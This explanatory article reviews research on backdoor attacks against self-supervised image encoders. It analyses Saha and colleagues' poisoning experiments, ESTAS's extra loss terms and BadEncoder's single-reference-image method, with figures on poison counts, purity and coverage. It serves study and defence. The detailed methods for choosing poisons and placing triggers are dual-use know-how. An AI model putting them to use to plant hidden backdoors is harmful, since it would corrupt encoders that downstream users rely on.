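# Which images an attacker needs to backdoor an image encoder trained on unlabeled web pictures

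## Backdoors in image encoders trained without labels

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which other programs use to sort or search pictures. Developers train many encoders by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabeled pictures and a training task made from the pictures themselves. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in such a network during training. The network works normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, programs built on the network make a mistake the attacker chose.

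*DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defending encoders, distinguishes two ways of planting a backdoor: poisoning the training data and tampering with the training process. Tampering requires control over the training run. To poison the data, an attacker only needs to get some altered or specially made pictures, called poisons, into the set that the developer collects, and need not know the network's design or the training settings.

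One current encoder, DINOv3, was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of encoders on ultrasound images. Developers curate such sets largely by algorithm. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, compares raw data with data selected by clustering and retrieval methods. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) points out that inspecting every picture by hand would cost about as much as labeling every picture, the expense that self-supervised learning is meant to avoid.

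### Two views of every image

The most common recipe in the backdoor experiments is contrastive learning. A clear version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. Training goes in small steps. At each step the software draws a batch of *N* images and makes two views of each one: it crops a random part, resizes it, distorts the colors and blurs it a little. The encoder turns each of the 2*N* views into a feature vector, and a small extra network turns that into a second vector *z*, on which the training works. For two views *i* and *j* of the same image, the quantity to minimize is

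$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula distinguishes similar features from dissimilar ones. The sum runs over every other view in the batch. The loss is small when the two views of one image have similar features and the views of all other images have very different ones. With a batch of 8,192 images, the loss pushes each pair away from 16,382 other views. Some later methods, including BYOL and SimSiam, pull the two views of an image together without pushing other images away.

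This formula does not depend on what the picture shows. Training strengthens any feature that survives in both views of an image and helps tell that image from the rest, whether it is a dog's muzzle or something trivial. Most parts of a photograph have similar colors, so Chen and colleagues suspected that networks trained with cropping alone could match two crops by their color distribution. They therefore distort the colors as well. A small patch that looks the same in every picture an attacker pastes it into is another trivial feature.

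### The classifier that somebody builds later

When training ends, the developer throws away the small extra network and keeps the encoder. Someone else who wants to sort pictures, say by dog breed, then collects some labeled photographs, runs them through the encoder and trains a downstream classifier on the resulting feature vectors. In the simplest and most common test, the encoder stays frozen and the classifier is linear, so it computes one weighted sum of the features per category and picks the category with the highest score. Since the encoder already extracts useful features, a few labeled pictures per category can be enough.

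The backdoor works even if the user's own pictures are clean. Suppose the poisoned encoder places every picture with the trigger close to Rottweilers in its feature space. The user trains a classifier on ordinary pictures of Rottweilers labeled "Rottweiler", and the classifier learns to give that label to pictures in that region. The user thus supplies the label, which the attacker could not do. At test time the attacker pastes the trigger onto a photograph of a teapot, the encoder places it among the Rottweilers, and the classifier labels it "Rottweiler". The trigger may be a colored square or, in some attacks, a change in the picture's frequencies too slight for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, notes in its classification of attacks that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data, because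 the attacker has to add the trigger first to the poisoned training pictures and later to the test picture.

### Why the pictures have to carry the link

An attacker can easily backdoor a model trained on labeled data by pasting the trigger onto any pictures and labeling them, for example, "Rottweiler", so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. This is called a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target category, which is the category the attacker wants the model to assign to pictures with the trigger. Self-supervised learning uses no labels, so an attacker can neither change them nor rely on them. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes attacks on self-supervised learning as manipulating the arrangement of features instead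 of the boundaries between categories.

A simplified calculation shows how a picture can do the work of a label. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, assume that the features of a poison are a blend of the features of the clean picture *x* and those of the trigger *r*:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the blend the trigger makes up. Contrastive learning pulls two views of the poison together, so it raises the product of two such blends. Multiplying out gives

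$$(1-\alpha)^2 A + \alpha^2 B + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,C$$

Here *A* is the product of the picture's features in the two views, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*⁺), where the plus sign marks the second view. *B* is the same product for the trigger's features. *C* is the sum of two mixed products, each of which multiplies the picture's features in one view by the trigger's features in the other.

The first term is ordinary training, which brings the picture closer to its second view, and the next does the same for the trigger. The last term creates the backdoor and grows as the trigger's features approach those of the picture underneath. Training therefore moves the trigger towards whatever the picture shows, such as a Rottweiler or a teapot. The factor α(1−α) is largest when α is 1/2 and is zero when α is 0 or 1, so a trigger creates no link if it is too faint to matter or so strong that it hides the picture.

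*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) puts the same idea in words: the content of the poisoned images links them to the target category, while the trigger links them to one another. Saha and colleagues had given a slightly different account, in which the trigger becomes part of the category's usual context because it always appears with the category, and is easier to detect than the animal itself.

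Both accounts explain why attackers usually take their poisons from the target category, but neither proves that they must. The calculation assumes that features blend linearly, which is only approximately true, and only for some encoders. It also treats one picture at a time, so it cannot show how many poisons are enough or how a mixed set would behave. For the attack to work, pictures carrying the trigger must end up near the target category in the feature space. Using pictures of that category is the obvious way to achieve this, but perhaps not the only one.

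### Measuring a backdoor

The experiments measure success in different ways. Saha and colleagues counted false positives, which are test pictures from other categories that the classifier puts into the target category once they carry the trigger. Interpreting this count requires knowing the size of the test set. ImageNet-100, a common dataset for these experiments, is a subset of the ImageNet photo collection with 100 categories and about 127,000 training images. Its test set has 50 pictures per category, or 5,000 in all. Of these, 4,950 are outside the target category, so 495 false positives would be a rate of 10%.

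In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) criticized using a raw count and instead reported the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying test pictures that the classifier puts into the target category. Both measures need a baseline from a clean encoder, because any classifier mistakes a few other dogs for Rottweilers even without an attack.

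Accuracy on clean pictures measures how well the poisoned encoder still does its ordinary job. The attacker wants to avoid a visible drop, because a user who notices one may choose another encoder. Zhang and colleagues call this accuracy "clean accuracy" for a clean encoder and "backdoored accuracy" for a poisoned one. The names are confusing because both are measured on test pictures without the trigger.

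Accuracy on pictures with the trigger is the share that the classifier still labels correctly. A drop in this accuracy is weak evidence of a targeted backdoor. The patch may hide part of the object, which lowers accuracy with a clean encoder too, or the errors may be spread over dozens of categories instead of falling in the one the attacker wanted.

The poison rate is the number of poisons divided by the number of training images. On ImageNet-100, 650 poisons give a rate of about 0.5%. Reaching the same rate in a collection of 1.689 billion images would take more than eight million poisons.

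### Supply and foresight

Most of these attacks rest on two assumptions about the attacker, which are easy to run together because the same experiment often grants both.

One requirement is getting enough poisoned pictures of the target category into the training collection. The attacker must first own pictures of that category, or at least be able to tell which pictures in a collection belong to it. Zhang and colleagues objected to earlier attacks because gathering hundreds of suitable pictures takes a lot of manual work. Saha and colleagues imagine an attacker who releases the poisoned copies on the web and expects scraping programs to pick up some of them. Li and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, allow for the losses by drawing their poisons at random from a larger stock of target-category pictures. An attacker with 10,000 photographs of Rottweilers would still have too few poisons in the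 collection if a crawler picked up only twelve.

The other assumption is that the attacker knows, before the encoder exists, which categories a later classifier will use. Zhang and colleagues include this in their definition of the attack, in which the attacker first selects the downstream tasks, then picks target categories within each task and assigns each category a trigger. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) still starts from a chosen task and a small set of pictures of the target category, and limits poisoned images to about 0.5% of the training data.

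Either assumption can hold without the other. An attacker may have a million Rottweiler photographs, but if the encoder's only users sort flowers, their classifier has no "Rottweiler" category for the trigger to target. The classifier will still assign pictures carrying the trigger to flower categories, and it may put them all in one or spread them across many. Conversely, an attacker may know that a hospital will sort its scans into six diagnoses but have no scans.

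An attacker may have to guess which categories a downstream dataset will include, but experiments can be set up in ways that don't test this. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, adds the target category to downstream datasets that lack it. When the training and downstream categories differed, Li and colleagues (2022) measured only how much accuracy fell on images with the trigger, not how often those images were classified as a chosen category. Both choices are reasonable for the studies' purposes.

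### Purity, coverage, and where the poisons come from

Describing how a set of poisons relates to a category takes two percentages, purity and coverage. Purity is the share of the poisons that belong to their most common category. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) call it the class consistency rate in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* Coverage is the share of a category's pictures that carry the trigger.

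In a made-up collection of 130,000 images, 1,300 show Rottweilers, and an attacker puts the trigger on 650 of those. Purity is 100% because every poisoned image shows a Rottweiler, and coverage is 50% because half the Rottweiler images carry the trigger. If the collection were a hundred times larger, with 130,000 Rottweilers among 13 million images, and the attacker still altered 650 of them, purity would stay at 100%, but coverage would drop to 0.5% and the poison rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.005%. The attacker would have to poison 65,000 images to restore 50% coverage. If the attacker instead spread 650 poisoned images evenly over ten categories of the small collection, with 1,300 images each, purity would be 10% and coverage of each category would be 5%.

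It is unclear which of these quantities an attack depends on. High purity means that the trigger always appears with the same kind of picture, as the calculation with *x* and *r* requires. High coverage means that pictures in the category often contain the trigger, which seems closer to Saha and colleagues' idea of the trigger as context. An experiment on a small collection that adds triggers to half of a category's pictures has both high purity and high coverage, so it cannot by itself show which one the attack depends on.

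Coverage also depends on how the poisoned images get into the dataset. NIST's definition of data poisoning covers inserting and modifying training samples, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) adds deletion. An attacker who alters pictures already in a collection needs access to that collection. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who puts the trigger on a chosen subset of a public dataset, leaves the rest unchanged, and offers the result for download as an unofficial copy. This attacker needs no pictures of their own but does need a way to find the right ones to alter. An attacker who adds pictures by posting them online for a crawler to collect doesn't need access to the existing data but must supply the pictures.

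Altering existing images also gives the attacker higher coverage than adding the same number of new ones. Altering 650 of 1,300 Rottweiler images poisons half the category. Adding 650 poisoned images leaves all 1,300 clean ones in place, so coverage is only a third, and the attacker would have to add 1,300 to reach a half. The poison rate is nearly the same whether the 650 images are altered or added, so a reader who looks only at that rate will miss the difference. Saha and colleagues altered half of one category's images in their first experiments, which favors the attacker.

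## The 2021 experiments: one category, random images and a family of cats

Taking all the poisoned images from the target category goes back to Saha and colleagues, who released their study in May 2021 and an enlarged version in 2022. In the first version, they put the trigger on all of the roughly 1,300 training pictures of one category, though they admitted that this was not feasible in practice. In the main test of the 2022 version, they used half of them, about 650. Drawing on the target category had become the standard description of the attack by 2023, when *Defending Against Patch Based Backdoor Attacks on Self Supervised Learning* explained it as pasting a trigger onto a few pictures of a "target" category.

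Saha and colleagues also tried poisons taken at random from the whole collection and from ten kinds of cat. These two smaller tests are the most direct evidence on whether the attacker needs pictures of the target category, but they are harder to interpret than the main test.

### Half of one category

For each run of the main test, the researchers picked a random category of ImageNet-100 and one of ten published triggers. Each trigger is a colored square, made by enlarging a random four-by-four grid of colors to 50 by 50 pixels. It covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. They pasted the square at a random spot on half of the category's pictures and trained an encoder on the whole collection. Then they trained a linear classifier on labels for 1% of the pictures, about 13 per category, none of them poisoned. Finally, they pasted the trigger onto every test picture and counted the false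 positives.

They did this for ten pairs of category and trigger and six training methods. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that compares each view with a long queue of features from earlier pictures. MSF works like BYOL but also pulls a view towards its nearest neighbors in the feature space. The remaining three learn other tasks instead of pulling views together. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, RotNet to tell how far a picture has been rotated, and Jigsaw to put shuffled tiles back in order.

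The rates below divide the false positives by the 4,950 test pictures outside the target category.

| Training method | Average false positives | Rate | Lowest of the ten pairs | Highest of the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 461 | 9.3% | 96, pickup truck (1.9%) | 1,480, tabby cat (29.9%) |
| BYOL | 1,442 | 29.1% | 289, vacuum cleaner (5.8%) | 3,682, gas mask (74.4%) |
| MSF | 830 | 16.8% | 14, Rottweiler (0.3%) | 2,520, ambulance (50.9%) |
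| MAE | 82 | 1.7% | 13, vacuum cleaner (0.3%) | 291, gas mask (5.9%) |
| RotNet | 63 | 1.3% | 13, American lobster (0.3%) | 154, laptop (3.1%) |
| Jigsaw | 58 | 1.2% | 5, tabby cat (0.1%) | 88, ambulance (1.8%) |

A classifier that guessed at random among 100 categories would make about 50 false positives. With clean encoders and the trigger pasted on, the ten results average 30 for MoCo v2, 32 for BYOL and 17 for MSF. The averages printed in the paper are lower (23, 15 and 13) and don't match its own rows. The attack clearly works on the three methods that pull views together, and hardly or not at all on the others. That fits the idea that pulling views together creates the backdoor, but the comparison is rough because the encoders also differed in other ways. The Jigsaw and RotNet encoders were poor, with about 20% accuracy on clean pictures. The MAE encoder was good, but Saha and colleagues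 retrained the whole network on the labeled pictures instead of freezing it, and they note that this may have weakened the backdoor.

Results vary widely around the averages. Tabby cats account for almost a third of all the MoCo v2 false positives, and the median pair comes to about 8%. Rottweiler poisons gave 966 false positives with BYOL but 14 with MSF, one fewer than a clean MSF encoder made. Ambulance poisons, by contrast, gave 2,520 with MSF and 103 with MoCo v2. An attacker who gets 650 suitable pictures into the collection may still fail to create a working backdoor.

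It is also unclear how much of the spread comes from the categories. Each category had its own trigger throughout, so tabby cats may be an easy target, or their trigger may have been a strong one. The table gives one result per pair, with no repeat runs to show how much of the variation is due to chance.

When the later user labels more pictures, the classifier improves, but in most of these tests the backdoor also becomes more effective. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifiers on 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the average number of false positives rose to 606 (12%) for MoCo v2, 1,872 (38%) for BYOL and 1,491 (30%) for MSF. For MoCo v2 and Rottweilers, the count rose from 458 to 1,310.

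### From 65 poisons to 1,300

A further test with MoCo v2 varied the number of poisoned pictures, all still from the target category. Poisoning every picture in the category, a poison rate of 1%, produced an average of 1,683 false positives, or 34%. At 0.5%, the rate in the main test, the average was 461. At 0.05%, about 65 pictures, the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder.

Doubling the poisons from 650 to 1,300 therefore more than tripled the false positives. The first version of the study shows a similar jump, from 571 to 2,383, with classifiers trained on all the labels. But the second 650 poisons also replaced the last clean pictures of the category, so the encoder was never trained on a Rottweiler without the square. The number of poisons, the poison rate and the coverage all rise together in this series, and any of them could have caused the increase.

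Saha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a few hundred poisons could be enough at a lower poison rate in a much larger collection with more pictures per category. Those poisons would be a small part of a large category, so the suggestion assumes that success depends on the number of poisons rather than the share of the category they make up.

### 6,500 random pictures

For the mixed-category test, the researchers pasted the trigger onto 5% of the ImageNet-100 training pictures, about 6,500, chosen at random. They trained MoCo v2 encoders with five of the ten triggers and used 1% of the labels to train the classifier. They didn't expect the classifier to assign pictures with the trigger to any one category, so they measured only the drop in accuracy on those pictures, which on average was from 46.6% to 41.7%.

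That average comes mostly from one trigger. The last column of the table shows the change the same trigger produced in the main test, which used a tenth as many poisons, all from a single category.

| Trigger | Accuracy with a clean encoder | Accuracy after 6,500 random poisons | Change in points | Change after 650 poisons from one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.5% | 30.6% | −15.9 | −11.3 (Rottweiler) |
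| 12 | 46.4% | 46.5% | +0.1 | −0.7 (ambulance) |
| 14 | 46.6% | 42.6% | −4.1 | −5.2 (laptop) |
| 16 | 47.0% | 45.3% | −1.7 | −5.0 (pirate ship) |
| 18 | 46.6% | 43.4% | −3.2 | −1.9 (vacuum cleaner) |
| Average | 46.6% | 41.7% | −4.9 | −4.8 |

Trigger 10 accounts for nearly two thirds of the total drop. The other four triggers average a drop of 2.2 points, and trigger 12 did no damage. The same two triggers rank highest and lowest in the last column, where the poisons all came from one category. Five triggers are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that MoCo v2 learns some colored squares more easily than others, regardless of the pictures underneath.

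On the same five triggers, an attacker using random images needs 6,500 poisons to do practically the same damage as 650 from one category. Saha and colleagues write that random poisons reduced accuracy much less than poisons from one category, despite outnumbering them. They suspect that a trigger spread over many categories forms no strong link with any. Their claim about accuracy was true of the paper's first version, in which 1,300 poisons from one category brought accuracy down from 46.6% to 33.7%, against 41.7% for the random ones. They kept the sentence in 2022, although it was no longer true after they halved the number of poisons in the main test.

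Accuracy is also the wrong measure here. With trigger 10, the random poisons made the classifier wrong on about 790 more of the 5,000 test pictures, but Saha and colleagues don't report which categories it put them in. If most went into one category, the attacker has a working backdoor, though into a category that nobody chose. The first version had a suitable measure, the number of false positives in the target category divided by the number in the category with the most, but they applied it only to the attacks with a chosen target.

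The random test also spread its 6,500 poisons over 100 categories, or about 65 per category, which is the number at which the single-category attack stopped working. Purity was therefore about 1%, and coverage of every category was only about 5%. Even if the mixing did no harm, no category had enough poisons to make a backdoor by itself, so the test doesn't show whether the random poisons failed to link the trigger to a category because they were mixed or because there were too few in each category.

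### Dogs and cats

Another pair of experiments used ImageNet-1k, the set of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories from which ImageNet-100 is taken. Many of its categories resemble each other, including dozens of dog breeds. Saha and colleagues put trigger 10 on all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweilers, a poison rate of 0.1%, and trained a MoCo v2 encoder. Test pictures with the trigger produced 1,013 false positives for "Rottweiler", compared with 52 with a clean encoder.

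The ImageNet-1k test set has 50 pictures per category, so 49,950 are outside the target category. The 1,013 false positives are only 2% of these. In the first version of the study, which used ImageNet-100, putting the same trigger on every Rottweiler gave 2,111 false positives, or 43%. Purity and coverage were 100% both times, and the number of poisons was about the same. However, ImageNet-1k had a poison rate ten times lower, and its classifier had far more categories.

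Many of the missing errors were probably pictures classified as other dog breeds. The five most common wrong answers were Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. If the paper lists them in order of frequency, each of the first four drew at least as many pictures as Rottweiler, and the five together drew more than 5,000, about a tenth of the test set. The poisons seem to have moved pictures with the trigger into a part of the feature space where dogs lie, but not precisely among the Rottweilers. This fits a plot of the features from the ImageNet-100 tests, in which pictures with the trigger are scattered evenly in the clean encoder's feature space but gather close to the target category in the poisoned encoder's.

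If a trigger leads to a neighborhood, pictures from anywhere in it might work as poisons. The cat experiment comes closest to testing this. Saha and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to choose ten categories: Persian cat, Siamese cat, tabby cat, tiger cat, Egyptian cat, cougar, tiger, lynx, snow leopard and jaguar. They poisoned a tenth of the pictures in each, about 130 per category and 1,300 in all, again a poison rate of 0.1%.

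Five of the ten most common wrong answers were cats. Egyptian cat was the most common, with 1,538 false positives, followed by tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. The ten poisoned categories make up 1% of the collection's categories, so having five cats in the top ten is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

This is the best evidence in the study that an attacker doesn't need a large supply of one exact category. Purity and the coverage of each kind of cat were both only 10%, yet Egyptian cat, with about 130 poisons of its own, drew more false positives than Rottweiler did with 1,300. The poisons from the other cats presumably helped, because they all showed cats, so at the level of "cat" the set was as pure as the Rottweiler set.

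The result comes from one family of categories, and Saha and colleagues give no count for a clean encoder, which might already mistake many pictures for Egyptian cats. They also targeted the family as a whole. The attack would not have worked well for someone who wanted Siamese cats in particular, because Siamese cat is not among the top three. Nobody directly tested whether off-category poisons work when the categories are similar, which would have meant leaving a category out of the poisons and seeing whether its relatives alone could make it a target.

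### The trigger as context

The two versions of the study give opposite explanations of why the attack works. In 2021 Saha and colleagues attributed its success to random cropping, which sometimes leaves the trigger in only one of the two views of a poisoned image. Training then pulls the view with the trigger towards the view with only the dog, so the encoder learns to represent the trigger as similar to a dog.

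For the 2022 version they tested this idea and dropped it. MoCo v2 processes the two views of each picture in separate branches. In the test, a randomly chosen branch received a view of the poisoned picture and the other received a view of the clean original, so the trigger could never appear in both. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, or about 1%, although by the earlier explanation this should have worked well.

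They then added random pictures from all categories, at a poison rate of 0.5%, with the trigger available to both branches, in case the encoder had not learned to recognize the trigger. The count stayed low, at 47. They concluded that the trigger has to be available to both views of the target-category pictures, and replaced the cropping explanation with the one in which the trigger becomes part of the category's usual context.

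The result also exposes a gap in the calculation by Li and colleagues, which treats the features of a poison as a blend of picture and trigger. If only one view contains the trigger, the product that training raises becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) + \alpha\, f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)$$

The second term still pulls the trigger towards the Rottweiler. With α at 1/2, it is about as strong as the linking term in the ordinary attack, so the formula predicts a backdoor, but the experiment produced almost none. This is probably because the formula treats α as fixed, while training can change it. The encoder can match the two views by the dog alone, and it matches them better if it ignores the trigger, which brings α close to zero. In the ordinary attack, recognizing the trigger helps to match the views, because both can contain it.

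This would explain the 52 false positives but not fully the 47, because in that experiment the random pictures did reward the encoder for recognizing the trigger. Saha and colleagues' explanation is that the attack should still fail because the trigger no longer belongs to one category, which would make purity essential. But the rule that allowed the trigger in only one view of each target-category poison had already removed most of the effect before the random pictures were added. Testing whether they do harm would require adding them to the ordinary attack, which produced 461 false positives, and seeing how far that number drops.

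### What the tests leave open

A direct test of purity would keep the number of poisons at 650, replace a growing share of the Rottweilers with other pictures, and count the false positives at each step. Saha and colleagues instead tested 650 poisons at 100% purity and 6,500 at about 1%, and measured success differently in each case. The cats fall between these in purity, but that test used a different collection and a different number of poisons. We therefore can't tell from this study whether an attack with 80% Rottweilers would work almost as well as a pure one or fail.

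Later reruns of the attack have not filled the gap, since they also took all the poisons from one category. Their success rates on ImageNet-100 also differ. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports rates from 34% to 70%, depending on the training method, while *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates close to chance.

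The tests also differ from the web attack that Saha and colleagues describe. In that attack, the poisons join a category that other people have already filled, so coverage could easily be below 1%. The lowest coverage in the ImageNet-100 tests was 5%, and the attack failed there, though this may have been because there were only 65 poisons. No experiment in the study combined many poisons with a much larger number of clean pictures of the same category. The clean pictures could well matter, since Dai and colleagues blame them for the failure of two later attacks that work differently.

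## Finding the category's images in an unlabeled collection

Saha and colleagues could put the trigger on half the Rottweilers in ImageNet-100 because ImageNet is labeled. In an unlabeled collection, an attacker would first have to find the Rottweilers. *ESTAS* (Xue and Lou, 2022) calculates how many pictures that attacker would have to look at and proposes an attack that needs only one picture of the target category.

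### How long the search takes

In their calculation, the attacker goes through the collection in random order and decides for each picture whether it belongs to the target category. Xue and Lou write the expected number of looks as a long sum of binomial coefficients, but a simpler argument gives the same answer. Call the size of the collection *N*, the number of target-category pictures in it *N*ₜ, and the number the attacker wants PN (a single quantity, despite its two letters). The target pictures cut the rest of the collection into *N*ₜ + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first target picture and the one after the last. In a random order, every stretch has the same expected length, (*N* − *N*ₜ)/(*N*ₜ + 1). The attacker has to get through PN stretches and PN target pictures, so the expected number of looks is

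$$\mathrm{PN} + \mathrm{PN}\,\frac{N-N_t}{N_t+1} = \frac{\mathrm{PN}\,(N+1)}{N_t+1}$$

The table applies this to ImageNet-100 and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

| Collection | Training pictures | In the target category | Wanted | Expected looks | Xue and Lou's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 1,270 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
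| ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 1,270 | 635 | 63,450 | none |
| ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 1,270 | 1,270 | 126,901 | 126,901 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 49,901 | 49,901 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 4,999 | 4,912 |

Only the CIFAR-10 figures disagree. They differ by less than 2%, and Xue and Lou's figure is probably a mistake. Xue and Lou make a more important mistake about Saha and colleagues' attack. They write that it needs 0.5% of ImageNet-100, "i.e., 1270" pictures, and that the attacker must look at 126,901 pictures to find them. But 1,270 pictures are 1% of the collection, which is the whole category. The success rates they quote for comparison come from the 2022 test that altered half the category, and finding that half would require looking at about 63,450 pictures.

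To find half of a category's pictures, an attacker has to look through about half the collection, however large it is. Finding a single picture takes about 100 looks if one picture in 100 belongs to the category, and about a million if one in a million does.

Xue and Lou call this search prohibitively expensive, which seems too strong for ImageNet-100. Inspecting 63,450 pictures at two seconds each would take about 35 hours. They are right about a web collection, at least if a person inspects the pictures. At the same speed, going through half of the 1.689 billion Instagram pictures used to train DINOv3 would take more than fifty years without a break. The attacker could shorten the search a great deal by using an existing encoder to group similar pictures and then inspecting only a few from each group.

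### Pictures from somewhere else

The count applies only to an attacker who alters pictures already in the collection, for example to offer a doctored copy of a public dataset for download. An attacker who adds pictures can get them from a source already sorted by category, such as ImageNet itself or a web search. If nine in ten search results for "Rottweiler" show one, collecting 650 means checking about 720 pictures. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, also used pictures from the internet, including trucks and traffic signs, though they needed only a few.

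Adding pictures from public sources makes common categories easy to target, but it doesn't help with a category that has no public source, such as a hospital's unpublished scans. Adding pictures also gives lower coverage than altering the same number of existing ones.

An image generator could supply target pictures without any search. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) makes poisons with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a tampered diffusion model whose pictures match the user's request but carry hidden triggers when they show the target category. The attack targets classifiers trained on those pictures. No study seems to have tested generated pictures as poisons for a self-supervised encoder.

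Such a test could fail even if the pictures looked perfect to a person. If generated Rottweilers share a faint texture that photographs lack, the encoder might link the trigger to that texture and place both away from real Rottweilers.

### One terrier and two extra loss terms

Xue and Lou's attack gets by with one target picture because it changes the training itself. In the BYOL version, the software makes three views of every training picture instead of two and pastes the trigger onto the third. It takes a fourth view from the attacker's single target picture, which in their example shows a toy terrier. Training then minimizes

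$$L = L_S + \lambda_1 L_G + \lambda_2 L_L$$

*L*_S is the ordinary BYOL loss, which pulls the two clean views together. The other two terms pull the view with the trigger towards the terrier. *L*_L compares their feature vectors, and *L*_G compares the vectors that the small extra network makes from those features. Both terms are 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grow as the angle between them widens. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the encoder learns mostly from *L*_S at first.

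The extra terms compare two views, only one of which has the trigger. Saha and colleagues' attack almost stopped working when they allowed the trigger in only one view, probably because the encoder could match the views by the dog alone. Here it can't, because the view with the trigger may show an egret or a laptop, while the other always shows the terrier. The trigger is the only thing that all the altered views share, so the encoder can lower the loss by treating it as a sign of the terrier.

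The content of the altered pictures therefore hardly matters. The trigger appears on pictures from all 100 categories, so purity is about 1%, as in Saha and colleagues' test with random poisons. But here the loss itself links the trigger to the target category.

The attack also pastes the trigger on after the software has cropped and recolored the picture. A trigger added beforehand may lose a corner or change color during training, although the encoder will later see it whole. Pasting it on afterward helps, but less than the extra loss terms do. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time with the trigger pasted on after cropping and 91.2% with it pasted on before. In a test of the loss on five CIFAR-10 categories, *L*_G alone averaged 70.0%, *L*_L alone averaged 67.2% with results from 4.9% to 98.8%, and the two together averaged 99.9%.

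The 98.5% is the average for BYOL over the same ten pairs of trigger and category that Saha and colleagues used, though the ten printed results average 98.3%. The original attack averaged 29.1% on those pairs. With MoCo v2, the average is 90.7%, compared with 9.3% for the original attack. The large spread between categories is also gone, with the lowest BYOL result at 96.1%, for laptops. Accuracy on clean pictures stays close to that of a clean encoder.

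Only someone who runs the training can add these terms or paste the trigger on after cropping. Xue and Lou accept this and assume the attacker is a dishonest provider, or someone who trains a backdoored encoder and shares it on a site such as GitHub. Their comparison of 100 looks with 126,901 is misleading because it credits the method with a reduction that comes from giving the attacker more power. An attacker with that power may not need to search the collection, since the loss doesn't require the terrier to come from it.

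### BadEncoder's unreliable single image

Jia and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that an attacker who controls the training needs only one picture of the target category, called the reference image. The attacker takes a clean, trained encoder and retrains it on a set of ordinary pictures. The loss pulls the features of pictures with the trigger towards those of the reference image. It also keeps the features of the reference image and of all clean pictures close to what the original encoder produced.

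The test used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier for STL-10, another collection with ten categories. With one picture of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. Without the pull towards the reference image, the success rate was 9.5%, slightly below the 10.4% for a clean encoder.

The size of the original collection no longer matters for this attacker. OpenAI trained the CLIP encoder on 400 million captioned pictures, so poisoning 0.5% of them would take two million pictures. Jia and colleagues instead backdoored the trained encoder using one reference image for each target and the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Success rates were above 99% on all three downstream tasks they tried.

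The original collection does not need to contain the target category. CIFAR-10 has no category for traffic signs, yet the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a single picture of a priority sign. By contrast, Dai and colleagues say the Noisy Alignment attack, which only poisons data, needs the target category in both the unlabeled collection and the downstream dataset.

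An attack that uses a single reference image can fail. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks one at a time and got success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The downstream classifier did not recognize the second and third pictures as trucks, so it did not label other pictures as trucks when the attack mapped them to the same place in the feature space. Using all three pictures together brought the rate back to 99.2%. The high rates in their main results come from reference images that the classifier classified correctly.

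Xue and Lou repeated this kind of test on ImageNet-100 with ten pictures of tabby cats, again one at a time. BadEncoder's success rate averaged 20.5%, while their own attack averaged 97.5% and never fell below 92.7%. They report three successes for BadEncoder, but in their table the trigger led to the right category for only two pictures, with rates of 75.3% and 77.9%. A third picture reached 46.2%, but the table lists toy terrier as the category hit by mistake. For the other seven pictures, BadEncoder hit "house cat" or "alley cat".

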